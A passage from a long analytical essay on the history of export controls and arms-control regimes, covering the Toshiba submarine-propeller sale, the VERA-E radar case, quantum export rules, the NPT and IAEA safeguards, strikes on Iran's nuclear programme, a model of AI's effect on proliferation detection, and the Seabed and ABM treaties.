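The naval analyst Norman Polmar therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had made the newest Soviet submarines quieter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. The Soviets had also reduced the noise of pumps and of water flowing past the hull, and had mounted engines on vibration-absorbing supports. Two of the machines went to a shipyard that built only surface ships.

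Cote attributes more of the quieting to the machines. The US Navy could still track the Victor III by the low-frequency sound of its propeller blades, and the nine-axis machines let the Soviets make swept-back blades that reduced this sound. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet submarines became silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived, though US authorities later contradicted one another about the timing.

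The two views are partly compatible. The machines came too late to have started the quieting programme or, probably, to have shaped the first Akula's original propeller. But a shipyard can replace a propeller, and Polmar expected the machines to help the Soviets make good ones faster and more cheaply. Even if the machines caused only a tenth of a $30 billion problem, that $3 billion would be about 100 times the price of all eight.

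### The VERA-E radar and China

In the VERA-E case, a government stopped a sale before delivery. VERA-E is a version of VERA, the Czech system that locates aircraft from their own transmissions. In early 2004 the Czech government licensed the export of six to China for about $57 million. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Seeks Czech Military Technology Through Europe’s Backdoor* reports that Washington feared China would use them to track American ships and aircraft near Taiwan, or sell copies to countries such as Iran.

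Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, pressed the Czech foreign minister to stop the sale. AFP's *US wants to intercept Czech, China radar deal* (2004) reported that the licence was still valid on 17 May 2004. It also relayed a Czech newspaper report that the United States wanted to buy VERA systems itself, partly as compensation. The Czech cabinet then revoked the licences, apparently that same month, though the Jamestown Foundation dates the final refusal to the autumn. Willoughby's *Government to halt export of radar system to China* gives Czech foreign policy interests as the cabinet's reason.

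The compensation disappointed the Czechs. The Pentagon bought one system for testing, and Estonia bought another, apparently with some American money. If each cost about as much as those meant for China, the two sales replaced a third of the lost business. According to Flight International, Czech arms makers also complained that British and other companies had sold fighter radars to China.

Blocking the complete system did not block all of its technology. The manufacturer, ERA, used similar parts in its civilian systems for tracking airliners, and China was building many airports. The Jamestown Foundation reported fears that China would acquire components through these civilian systems, along with the software, which would be easy to transfer unnoticed.

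Ukraine made a comparable system, Kolchuga, and reportedly sold some to China. Chinese state-owned companies have since displayed their own passive systems, including the YLC-20 and DWL002, though it is unclear how much these owe to foreign designs. The refusal probably delayed China's access to a mature system, but it did not block the capability permanently.

### Controls on quantum technology

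In November 2021 the United States restricted exports to eight named Chinese technology organisations instead of setting a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021) shows that only three of the eight were quantum organisations: a national laboratory in Hefei, the company QuantumCTek and its Shanghai affiliate. The Bureau accused these three of acquiring or trying to acquire American items for military purposes. It said the other five, all microelectronics companies, were supporting the modernisation of China's armed forces.

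Controlling the buyer avoids the problem that computers posed in the 1990s. The rule covers every item subject to US export regulations, even slow or ordinary ones, so a listed laboratory cannot legally get round it by ordering many slower machines. But it does not cover foreign products with too little American technology to fall under those regulations, and an unlisted company might buy on the laboratory's behalf.

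The United States widened the controls in 2024. In May it listed another 22 Chinese organisations over quantum technology. In September it began requiring licences for certain quantum computers, the refrigerators that cool them to near absolute zero, and related parts and software. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others adopted similar rules outside Wassenaar, where the need for consensus gives Russia a veto over changes to the lists.

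Chinese quantum computing has continued to advance despite the controls, though China might have gone faster or spent less without them. In December 2024 QuantumCTek and its partners announced a computer with a 504-qubit chip (a qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer), and QuantumCTek has developed its own refrigerators. In March 2025 Chinese researchers described a 105-qubit processor, Zuchongzhi 3.0, that performed well against leading American ones.

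These results have little bearing on detecting submarines or stealth aircraft, because the machines are computers and not sensors. The 2024 rules on computers and refrigerators would do little to stop China from building a better magnetometer, since many magnetometers work at room temperature.

### Signs that a control is failing

The way a sale is carried out can reveal that the stated end use is false, even when the documents look sound. Wrubel notes that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over 18 months to install the Toshiba machines, and that Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. That was a lot of attention for supposedly simple equipment, but Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice.

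New intermediaries are another sign. The November 2021 rule also added affiliates of Corad Technology in China, Japan and Singapore, more than two years after the United States listed the parent company. The affiliates had been involved in selling Western technology to Iran's military and space programmes, among others. A Pakistani company on the same list had been buying goods for another company listed in 2018.

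Export controls also weaken when other suppliers sell the restricted goods. Toshiba employees said they had seen a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" in the Leningrad factory. Norwegian police later reported that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years. All four countries belonged to CoCom. Goods also reached the Soviet bloc through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were not members.

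Such sales put exporters who obey the rules at a disadvantage. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American machine-tool maker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because France was already selling similar presses. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American company's application.

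It is harder to detect when a buyer is replacing imports with its own equipment, because it may be learning from the equipment it has already obtained. Kumagai recalled that Soviet technicians watched Toshiba's staff install the machines by day, repeated the work at a nearby site by night, and came back exhausted in the morning. If such a buyer later orders less, it could mean that the control is working or that the buyer no longer needs the imports.

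## Building a wider regime: the nuclear model

The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons go further than export controls. They bind most suppliers and also give other states reasons not to want the bomb. Governments agreed on them only after a much more ambitious plan failed.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 an American government committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own atomic technology and develop its peaceful uses, as the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* explains. This would have made inspection easier, because any enrichment plant run by a state would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for.

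That June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with a revised version that added punishments. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister, relays the list of offences, which included possessing a bomb or bomb material illegally and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under Baruch's proposal, no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

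The two superpowers disagreed about the order of steps. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its stockpile in stages, each after the authority had put another stage of control into effect, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. Each country's plan put the risk on the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs to use against it. If the ban came first, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and the Soviet Union was in fact building the one it tested in 1949.

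Inspection was a particular threat to the Soviet Union, which relied on secrecy to make up for its weakness. It later offered periodic inspections of declared plants but would not accept an authority that owned them. According to a record in the National Library of New Zealand, Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, called the proposed authority a trust that the United States would dominate through its voting majority.

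The ban on vetoes probably did more harm than good, since punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules were. *Time*'s *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the ban "unrealistic". The commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

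The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as an exchange

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much less of the great powers. They kept their weapons and vetoes, and most inspections were of other states.

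| | What they promise | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) | Not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them; to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Fewer new nuclear rivals |
| All other members | Not to acquire nuclear weapons; to accept inspection of all their nuclear material | Access to peaceful nuclear technology, and neighbours who make the same promise |

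The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal exchange. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise to disarm but have no deadline, and they open only selected facilities to inspectors, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Almost every other state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, largely out of concern about its neighbours. If two rivals both build bombs, they both pay for them and neither is safer. Each may be willing to go without if it is confident that the other will too, and inspections provide some of that confidence. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

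### Counting a bomb's worth of material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that carries out the inspections, therefore keeps accounts of the material. For each plant, its inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

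The unit for judging the result is the "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the IAEA's definition as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so a bomb can contain less. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 6 kg of plutonium.

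It is hard to notice 8 kg of plutonium missing from a large plant. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and its measurements have a standard error of 1%. Over a year that error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors need a standard error of no more than about 2.7 kg. They would have to balance the accounts after every 270 kg, or about every 12 days, and could expect one or two false alarms a year. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which do not require such precise measurements.

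The same unit shows how much a stockpile matters. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained 264 kg of uranium-235. That is a little over ten units of 25 kg, in line with the IAEA's estimate that the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Nuclear material accounts cover only what a state has declared. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

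### Rules for suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its "trigger list" names items, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, that members should export only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards. After discovering how much Iraq had bought, the members added controls on dual-use goods in 1992 and agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just on the items sold.

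The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus and cannot punish members. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. This let India import reactors and fuel without joining the NPT, and weakened the claim that states have to give up the bomb to get civilian technology.

Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. A simple early nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is far enough to matter between neighbouring rivals. Members should normally refuse to export such systems.

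A clear limit is easy to apply, but manufacturers can design missiles to fall just below it. Russia, for example, advertised an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. A rocket can also fly further with a lighter load, so officials have to consider what it could do as well as what the seller advertises. Countries outside the regime can sell what members refuse to, as North Korea did when it supplied missiles to buyers including Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

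### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya all ended programmes that could have led to a bomb. (Kennedy's forecast may have been too high, so the regime cannot take credit for the whole difference.)

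The worst failure of supply controls began in the Netherlands, where the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working for an engineering company in the early 1970s. Khan used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, then sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network ordered parts from workshops and middlemen in several countries, so most suppliers did not see the whole purchase. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Two months later, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

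North Korea showed that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. The country joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the violation, but attacking North Korea risked a devastating war, and China was unwilling to put enough pressure on it.

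There are several rival explanations for why proliferation has been so limited, and none fits every case.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Supply controls | Iraq in the 1980s, which fell back on an obsolete enrichment method partly because the parts were easier to get | Sweden and Italy, which could make centrifuges themselves but have not built a bomb |
| Alliance guarantees | West Germany and Japan, which relied on American protection | Britain and France, which built bombs as members of NATO |
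| Pressure | South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States | Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs despite sanctions |
| Lack of desire | Argentina and Brazil, as their rivalry faded | South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments wanted the option |

The causes also overlap. Supply controls, an alliance and pressure worked together in the 1970s, when the United States discouraged France from selling South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium and warned South Korea that it could lose American protection if it pursued a bomb.

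Lack of desire is probably the main reason more states have not built nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to produce fissile material but have not made weapons, so supply controls cannot be what stops them. These states don't want a bomb partly because they have alliances and trust their neighbours, which means that lack of desire is partly a result of the other causes. Supply controls matter most for states that want a bomb but lack the skill to make one, because they can cause a long delay in which governments and their motives may change.

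### Force and sabotage as a backstop

Some states have attacked a rival's nuclear programme when other measures failed. Across 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, peacetime raids caused modest delays, while wartime raids often missed important targets.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the most disputed case. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Iraq might eventually have started such a programme without the raid, but the raid did not end the danger.

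*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief also by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that can already produce fissile material can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria seems to fit the early-stage case, since it is not known to have replaced the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The brief counts only three such targeted attacks up to 2011, so this is only a plausible hypothesis.

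More recent evidence comes from Iran, where Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuge motors at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* links the worm to the replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a ninth of those installed. It concludes that Stuxnet may have succeeded for a while if its makers had only the limited aim of setting Iran back.

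Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage from Stuxnet inconclusive and argued that the worm might have helped Iran on balance. The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. That growth rules out a lasting halt to enrichment, though the stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet.

In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept strict inspections in return for sanctions relief. Negotiators meant the deal to keep Iran at least a year away from enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then expanded its programme, as Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) recounts. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after sabotage cut the power at Natanz, calling this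 a response to the sabotage.

Early estimates varied widely on how long the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that a classified American assessment put the delay at perhaps a few months, while the director of national intelligence said rebuilding would take years. The Pentagon estimated a delay of close to two years, according to Al-Monitor (2025).

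Later American intelligence estimates were nearer the low end. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported that Iran had needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and nine to twelve months afterwards. The strikes therefore added three to nine months. The war that began in February 2026 had not changed the estimate by May, partly because the United States mostly attacked other targets and partly because Iran's uranium was probably too deep underground to bomb. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may have caused a further delay that is hard to measure.

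The strikes also ended most inspections. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The IAEA also cannot account for the 440 kg of uranium.

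Before the strikes, if inspectors had noticed a dash for a bomb within a month, other governments would have had two to five months to respond. Iran now needs longer, but if it started in secret and nobody noticed for a year, those governments would have no warning. Intelligence agencies may notice sooner, but the strikes could have both lengthened the time Iran needs to build a bomb and shortened the warning.

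Iran argues that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes Iran's complaint that nobody can guarantee the United States would not use the information for further attacks. The four Western powers accuse Iran of stonewalling. Both sides may be right, since Coe and Vaynman's work shows how a real fear of attack can make a state refuse inspections that would also expose cheating.

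In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which have vetoes, opposed the decision. The veto still protects a violator backed by a great power, eighty years after Baruch's speech.

### Does AI help those who hide or those who look?

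Allison and Herzog argue that AI could help a state replace scarce experts, design weapons and plan an enrichment plant. It can also help inspectors search satellite images, trade records and earthquake data. They think detection is ahead today but could fall behind, because companies improve general-purpose AI continuously while governments tend to improve monitoring in bursts after a crisis.

Their model scores concealment and detection. Concealment starts at 20 and can rise to 120, while detection starts at 50 and rises to 59 in two steps. States attempt a secret programme about once every 20 years, or up to four times as often if concealment gains a large lead. The table shows three assumptions about how fast concealment technology improves. The dates when concealment overtakes detection follow from their equations.

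| Assumed doubling time of concealment technology | Concealment overtakes detection after | Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years | The same, if a large lead tempts more states | The same, with heavy early investment in detection as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 76% | 59% |

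In the model, detection catches nearly every programme while its score is higher than concealment's, and misses about nine in ten soon after it falls behind. The results therefore depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection, and Allison and Herzog chose the scores for illustration, not from measurements. Even the 0.3% depends on when the period in the table ends. Heavy investment raises detection to 82, but concealment reaches 80 by the tenth year and overtakes detection about four months after that period.

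The model is more useful for showing what to worry about than for estimating the risk. Better AI could make the final design and assembly of a bomb easier to hide, since a small laboratory may be enough, but it cannot supply the fissile material. Allison and Herzog accept that physics and the quantity of material still limit even a state with excellent AI, so looking for the production of that material remains the best way to detect a weapons program. They also conclude that if AI advances very fast, reducing states' desire for a bomb and restricting the technology would help more than better detection alone.

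### What carries over to sensors

Parts of the nuclear model would work for technologies that detect submarines or stealth aircraft. Suppliers can agree on a common list of items to control, as they already do for hydrophones, and set performance thresholds, as they do for missiles. A sensor regime might need fewer members, because only a few states could afford to search an ocean.

The exchange at the centre of the NPT, in which states give up the bomb but can still have nuclear power, is harder to copy. A navy that gave up submarine detection could not defend its ships against ordinary attack submarines. There is also no strong norm against sonar, which many navies regard as a normal defensive tool.

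The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that sensors need no scarce material that inspectors can count. Every nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a detection network can use common microphones and software that anyone with a copy can run. Advanced AI chips are closer to nuclear material in this respect. No particular number of microphones makes a network dangerous, either. If new software doubled the range of 1,000 microphones on the seabed, each could cover four times the area, but an inspector would still count 1,000.

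## Negotiating limits on sensors and defences, and acting alone when talks fail

A treaty could ban underwater listening networks altogether, though counting microphones would be a poor way to limit them. The Soviet Union proposed such a ban in 1969. Later proposals, from the Soviet Union and from American scientists, would have kept anti-submarine forces away from missile submarines. The United States accepted none of these proposals, but it agreed to limit missile defences and the radars that guide them.

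### The Seabed Treaty

In the late 1960s many governments worried that states might put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva. It would have banned all military uses of the seabed more than 12 nautical miles (22 km) from shore and opened every installation there to inspectors from any country that offered the same in return. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the ban would have covered submarine surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor, which the United States regarded as essential to its defence. The most important of these was SOSUS, the American network of hydrophones.

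The United States replied in May with a draft that banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It argued that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation, whereas installations for nuclear weapons would be large and difficult to conceal. The argument was reasonable, but American officials also wanted to protect their hydrophones. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State* (1969) told diplomats to assure allies that the American draft would not affect surveillance or missile submarines.

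Washington usually demanded more inspection than Moscow would allow, but this time the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted none. They noted that the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviets had little or nothing there to inspect. A right to inspect would let a country examine a device it had already found, but would not help it find a hidden one. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, admitted that this reversed a long-held American view. In *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, the two White House advisers wrote that the main question was whether the United States could let itself be seen asking for less inspection than the Russians would accept.

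Because SOSUS was still officially secret, American diplomats could not openly explain what they were defending or offer to trade part of it away. According to an issues paper attached to Smith's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, other countries could use a treaty, even one without inspections, to press the United States to reveal sensitive installations.

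That August, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for full demilitarisation and agreed that inspectors would have no access to installations. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, noted that Moscow had given up a strong propaganda advantage by doing so. In return, the United States accepted the 12-mile limit. According to the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State*, it also accepted a "right to verify", but only on the understanding that no country would have to disclose permitted activities.

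The Seabed Treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and covered only weapons of mass destruction. Its members promised to negotiate further limits on military uses of the seabed but have never agreed on any.

This was an easy bargain, because the United States had no plans to put nuclear weapons on the seabed and saw little incentive for the Soviet Union to do so. It therefore does little to show that states will give up weapons they want. The American refusal to give up SOSUS is fairly strong evidence that states will keep a sensor that works. Besides threatening Soviet missile submarines, SOSUS helped protect Atlantic shipping and could warn of missile submarines approaching the American coast for a surprise attack. A ban would have made the Soviet deterrent safer, but the United States would have lost both of these other uses.

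### Closing waters to submarine hunters

In 1972 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed a narrower limit. Each superpower's missile submarines could patrol large areas of ocean, called sanctuaries, that the other side's submarine hunters could not enter. *SSBN Survivability* (Hayes, 1982), a thesis by a US naval officer, examined this idea and several others.

Garwin thought missile submarines were already safe enough. But a sanctuary would calm exaggerated fears of a breakthrough in detection and reduce the risk that a navy fighting a conventional war would accidentally sink a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. In wartime, a missile submarine could travel on the surface to its sanctuary, or tow a buoy that identified it.

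One worry is that an enemy could bombard the whole sanctuary. Brian McCue, then a student at MIT, calculated how many one-megaton explosions that would take, assuming that each would destroy any submarine within 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km) and adding 35% for overlaps and misses. Covering the Sea of Okhotsk would take about 15,600. In 1982 the whole American strategic arsenal could have covered about as much area as 4,300 such explosions, and the Soviet arsenal about as much as 8,000. On these assumptions, bombarding a sanctuary half the size of the Sea of Okhotsk would have taken the entire Soviet arsenal.

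In March 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that both sides withdraw their missile submarines from their extensive patrol areas and confine them within agreed limits. Garwin's plan, by contrast, restricted the forces that hunted missile submarines and left the submarines themselves free to go anywhere. The White House replied that smaller patrol areas would make American submarines more vulnerable, and called Brezhnev's offer "entirely self-serving". The offer would also have moved American missiles further from Soviet territory, a long-standing Soviet aim.

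The US Navy had little to gain even from Garwin's version. It already considered its missile submarines safe in the open ocean, while the Soviet Union kept many of its own in defended waters near home. An agreement would have given legal protection to waters that the Soviet navy otherwise had to defend on its own. Allies also had concerns. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian defence official, feared that a sanctuary in the Barents Sea could weaken Norway's part in NATO's surveillance and encourage Soviet claims to oil and gas there.

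McCue pointed out that verification would be unusually convenient, because each side could patrol its own sanctuary for intruders. However, the Soviet navy had great difficulty detecting quiet American submarines, so it could not have been sure that they were staying out. If it had detected one, the United States could have denied the intrusion. Countries that most need a sanctuary are usually the least able to police it. A treaty between the superpowers also would not have bound the British and French navies.

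Hayes also assessed four narrower proposals.

| Proposal | Could the parties check it? | Hayes's view of the American position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban trailing missile submarines with active sonar | Yes, the pursued submarine would hear the pulses | Low cost, but it might lead to limits on silent tracking |
| Limit the number of nuclear attack submarines | Yes, shipbuilding is hard to hide | The navy needed them to protect ships and supply routes |
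| Ban large active sonars fixed to the seabed | Yes, they would be loud and difficult to install secretly | Neither side had any, but a ban could set a precedent for limiting SOSUS |
| Ban tests of missile warheads that explode underwater | Only partly | Worthwhile if the Soviets attached no other conditions |

The ban on active trailing would have been easy to verify but would have done little to protect Soviet submarines, because the US Navy preferred to follow them silently, by listening. A ban that covered silent trailing would have removed the real threat, but the crew being followed would not have noticed a successful violation.

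Limiting attack submarines would have avoided this problem by making it impossible to trail every missile submarine at once. McCue estimated that the United States would have needed 455 attack submarines to follow 75 Soviet missile submarines silently, or 142 if it used a powerful active sonar that did not yet exist. It had only 79 nuclear attack submarines. McCue still proposed that each side have only half as many attack submarines as its rival had missile submarines. With 62 Soviet missile submarines in service, the US Navy would have kept 31.

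The Soviet Union sometimes tried to link limits on submarine hunting to things the United States wanted. In 1978 American negotiators proposed banning tests of submarine-launched missiles on low, fast trajectories, which shorten the warning of an attack. The Soviets said they might agree as part of a wider deal on surprise attack that included severe limits on anti-submarine warfare. Such a deal would have made each side's retaliatory forces safer, but the two governments did not reach one.

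From 1986 Moscow made many more naval proposals, including zones free of anti-submarine forces. Lacy (1991) judged in the RAND study *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* that the Soviets had not thought several of these through. The United States objected that it lay between two oceans and depended on the sea to reach its allies, so even equal limits would hurt it more than the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, acknowledged American reluctance but said the two countries would have to discuss naval activities sooner or later.

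Lacy thought a steep cut in attack submarines was more promising than geographic limits at sea. The Soviet Union had 260 to 280 attack submarines and the United States had 92. Cutting both fleets to 50 would remove at least 210 Soviet submarines and 42 American ones. Both countries would benefit, because Soviet missile submarines would face about half as many American attack submarines and the United States would face far fewer Soviet ones. But Soviet officials showed no sign of offering such a cut in 1990, and both navies opposed cuts.

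All these proposals would have required the United States to give up its large lead in hunting submarines, and the Soviet Union never offered enough in return. Sanctuaries might have had a better chance between navies with similar ability to hunt submarines and similar fear of losing their own.

### The ABM Treaty

Missile defences were easier to limit because neither superpower expected to gain from a race to build them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prevented each from building a nationwide defence, and so protected the other's ability to retaliate. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site each (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The United States closed its only site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept one around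 Moscow.

The treaty also restricted radars. A missile defence needs powerful radars to track warheads and guide interceptors, and these take years to build. A state that already had them could quickly add interceptors and have a national defence before its rival could respond. But both sides also needed large radars to warn of an attack, and these can look much like the radars used for missile defence.

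The negotiators got round this by limiting where early-warning radars could go. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reproduces the rule that new ones must be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. There, a radar can detect incoming missiles, but it is more exposed to attack and cannot track warheads once they have passed over it towards cities in the interior. Satellites can check both the location and the direction, so nobody has to guess what the owner intends.

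Other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, had a ceiling on their "potential". The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) gives the definition:

potential = average transmitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres ≤ 3,000,000

Under a ceiling of 3 million watt-square metres, a radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could transmit an average of 30 kilowatts, and one with a 300-square-metre antenna could transmit 10. The product of average power and antenna area largely determines how far a radar can detect a target when it searches a given part of the sky in a given time. Range grows with the fourth root of this product, so a state that exceeded the ceiling by half would extend its radar's range by only 11%. Doubling the range would require 48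 million watt-square metres, a violation that would be much harder to hide. Small measurement errors or a little cheating would therefore do little to undermine the ceiling.

The ceiling did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space or for verifying treaties. These exceptions were practical, but they brought back the problem of judging a radar's purpose.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the end of the treaty

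In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It faced across Soviet territory, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* put it almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM treaty allowed. Reagan administration officials called it a violation, and some in Washington saw it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

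The Soviet Union built the radar at Krasnoyarsk mostly to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) recounts that the country needed a radar to cover missiles approaching from the northeast, but sites the treaty allowed, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure for construction. The military therefore chose an easier site and prepared a cover story. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that in June 1986 the CIA correctly concluded that the radar was meant to fill a gap in early warning. That December a Soviet official admitted in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty.

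Moscow took much longer to admit the violation publicly. In September 1987 it let members of the US Congress and their companions visit the radar and take more than 1,000 photographs. The next month the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to halt construction for a year, but the United States insisted that he dismantle the radar. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* shows that Soviet officials tried to bargain and complained about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. In October 1989 Shevardnadze called the station an "open violation", the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. The Soviet Union agreed to tear it down.

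The rule on location worked fairly well here. The United States noticed the violation before the radar was operating and could prove it from the radar's position and direction, even though the two sides disagreed about the radar's purpose. A rule about purpose alone would have left the United States with a much weaker case. The dispute still took six years to settle, and it ended only when Gorbachev badly wanted a treaty on long-range missiles.

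The treaty lasted until the United States no longer thought it worthwhile. In the 1990s American leaders became less worried about a Soviet or Russian attack and more worried about a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. It broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

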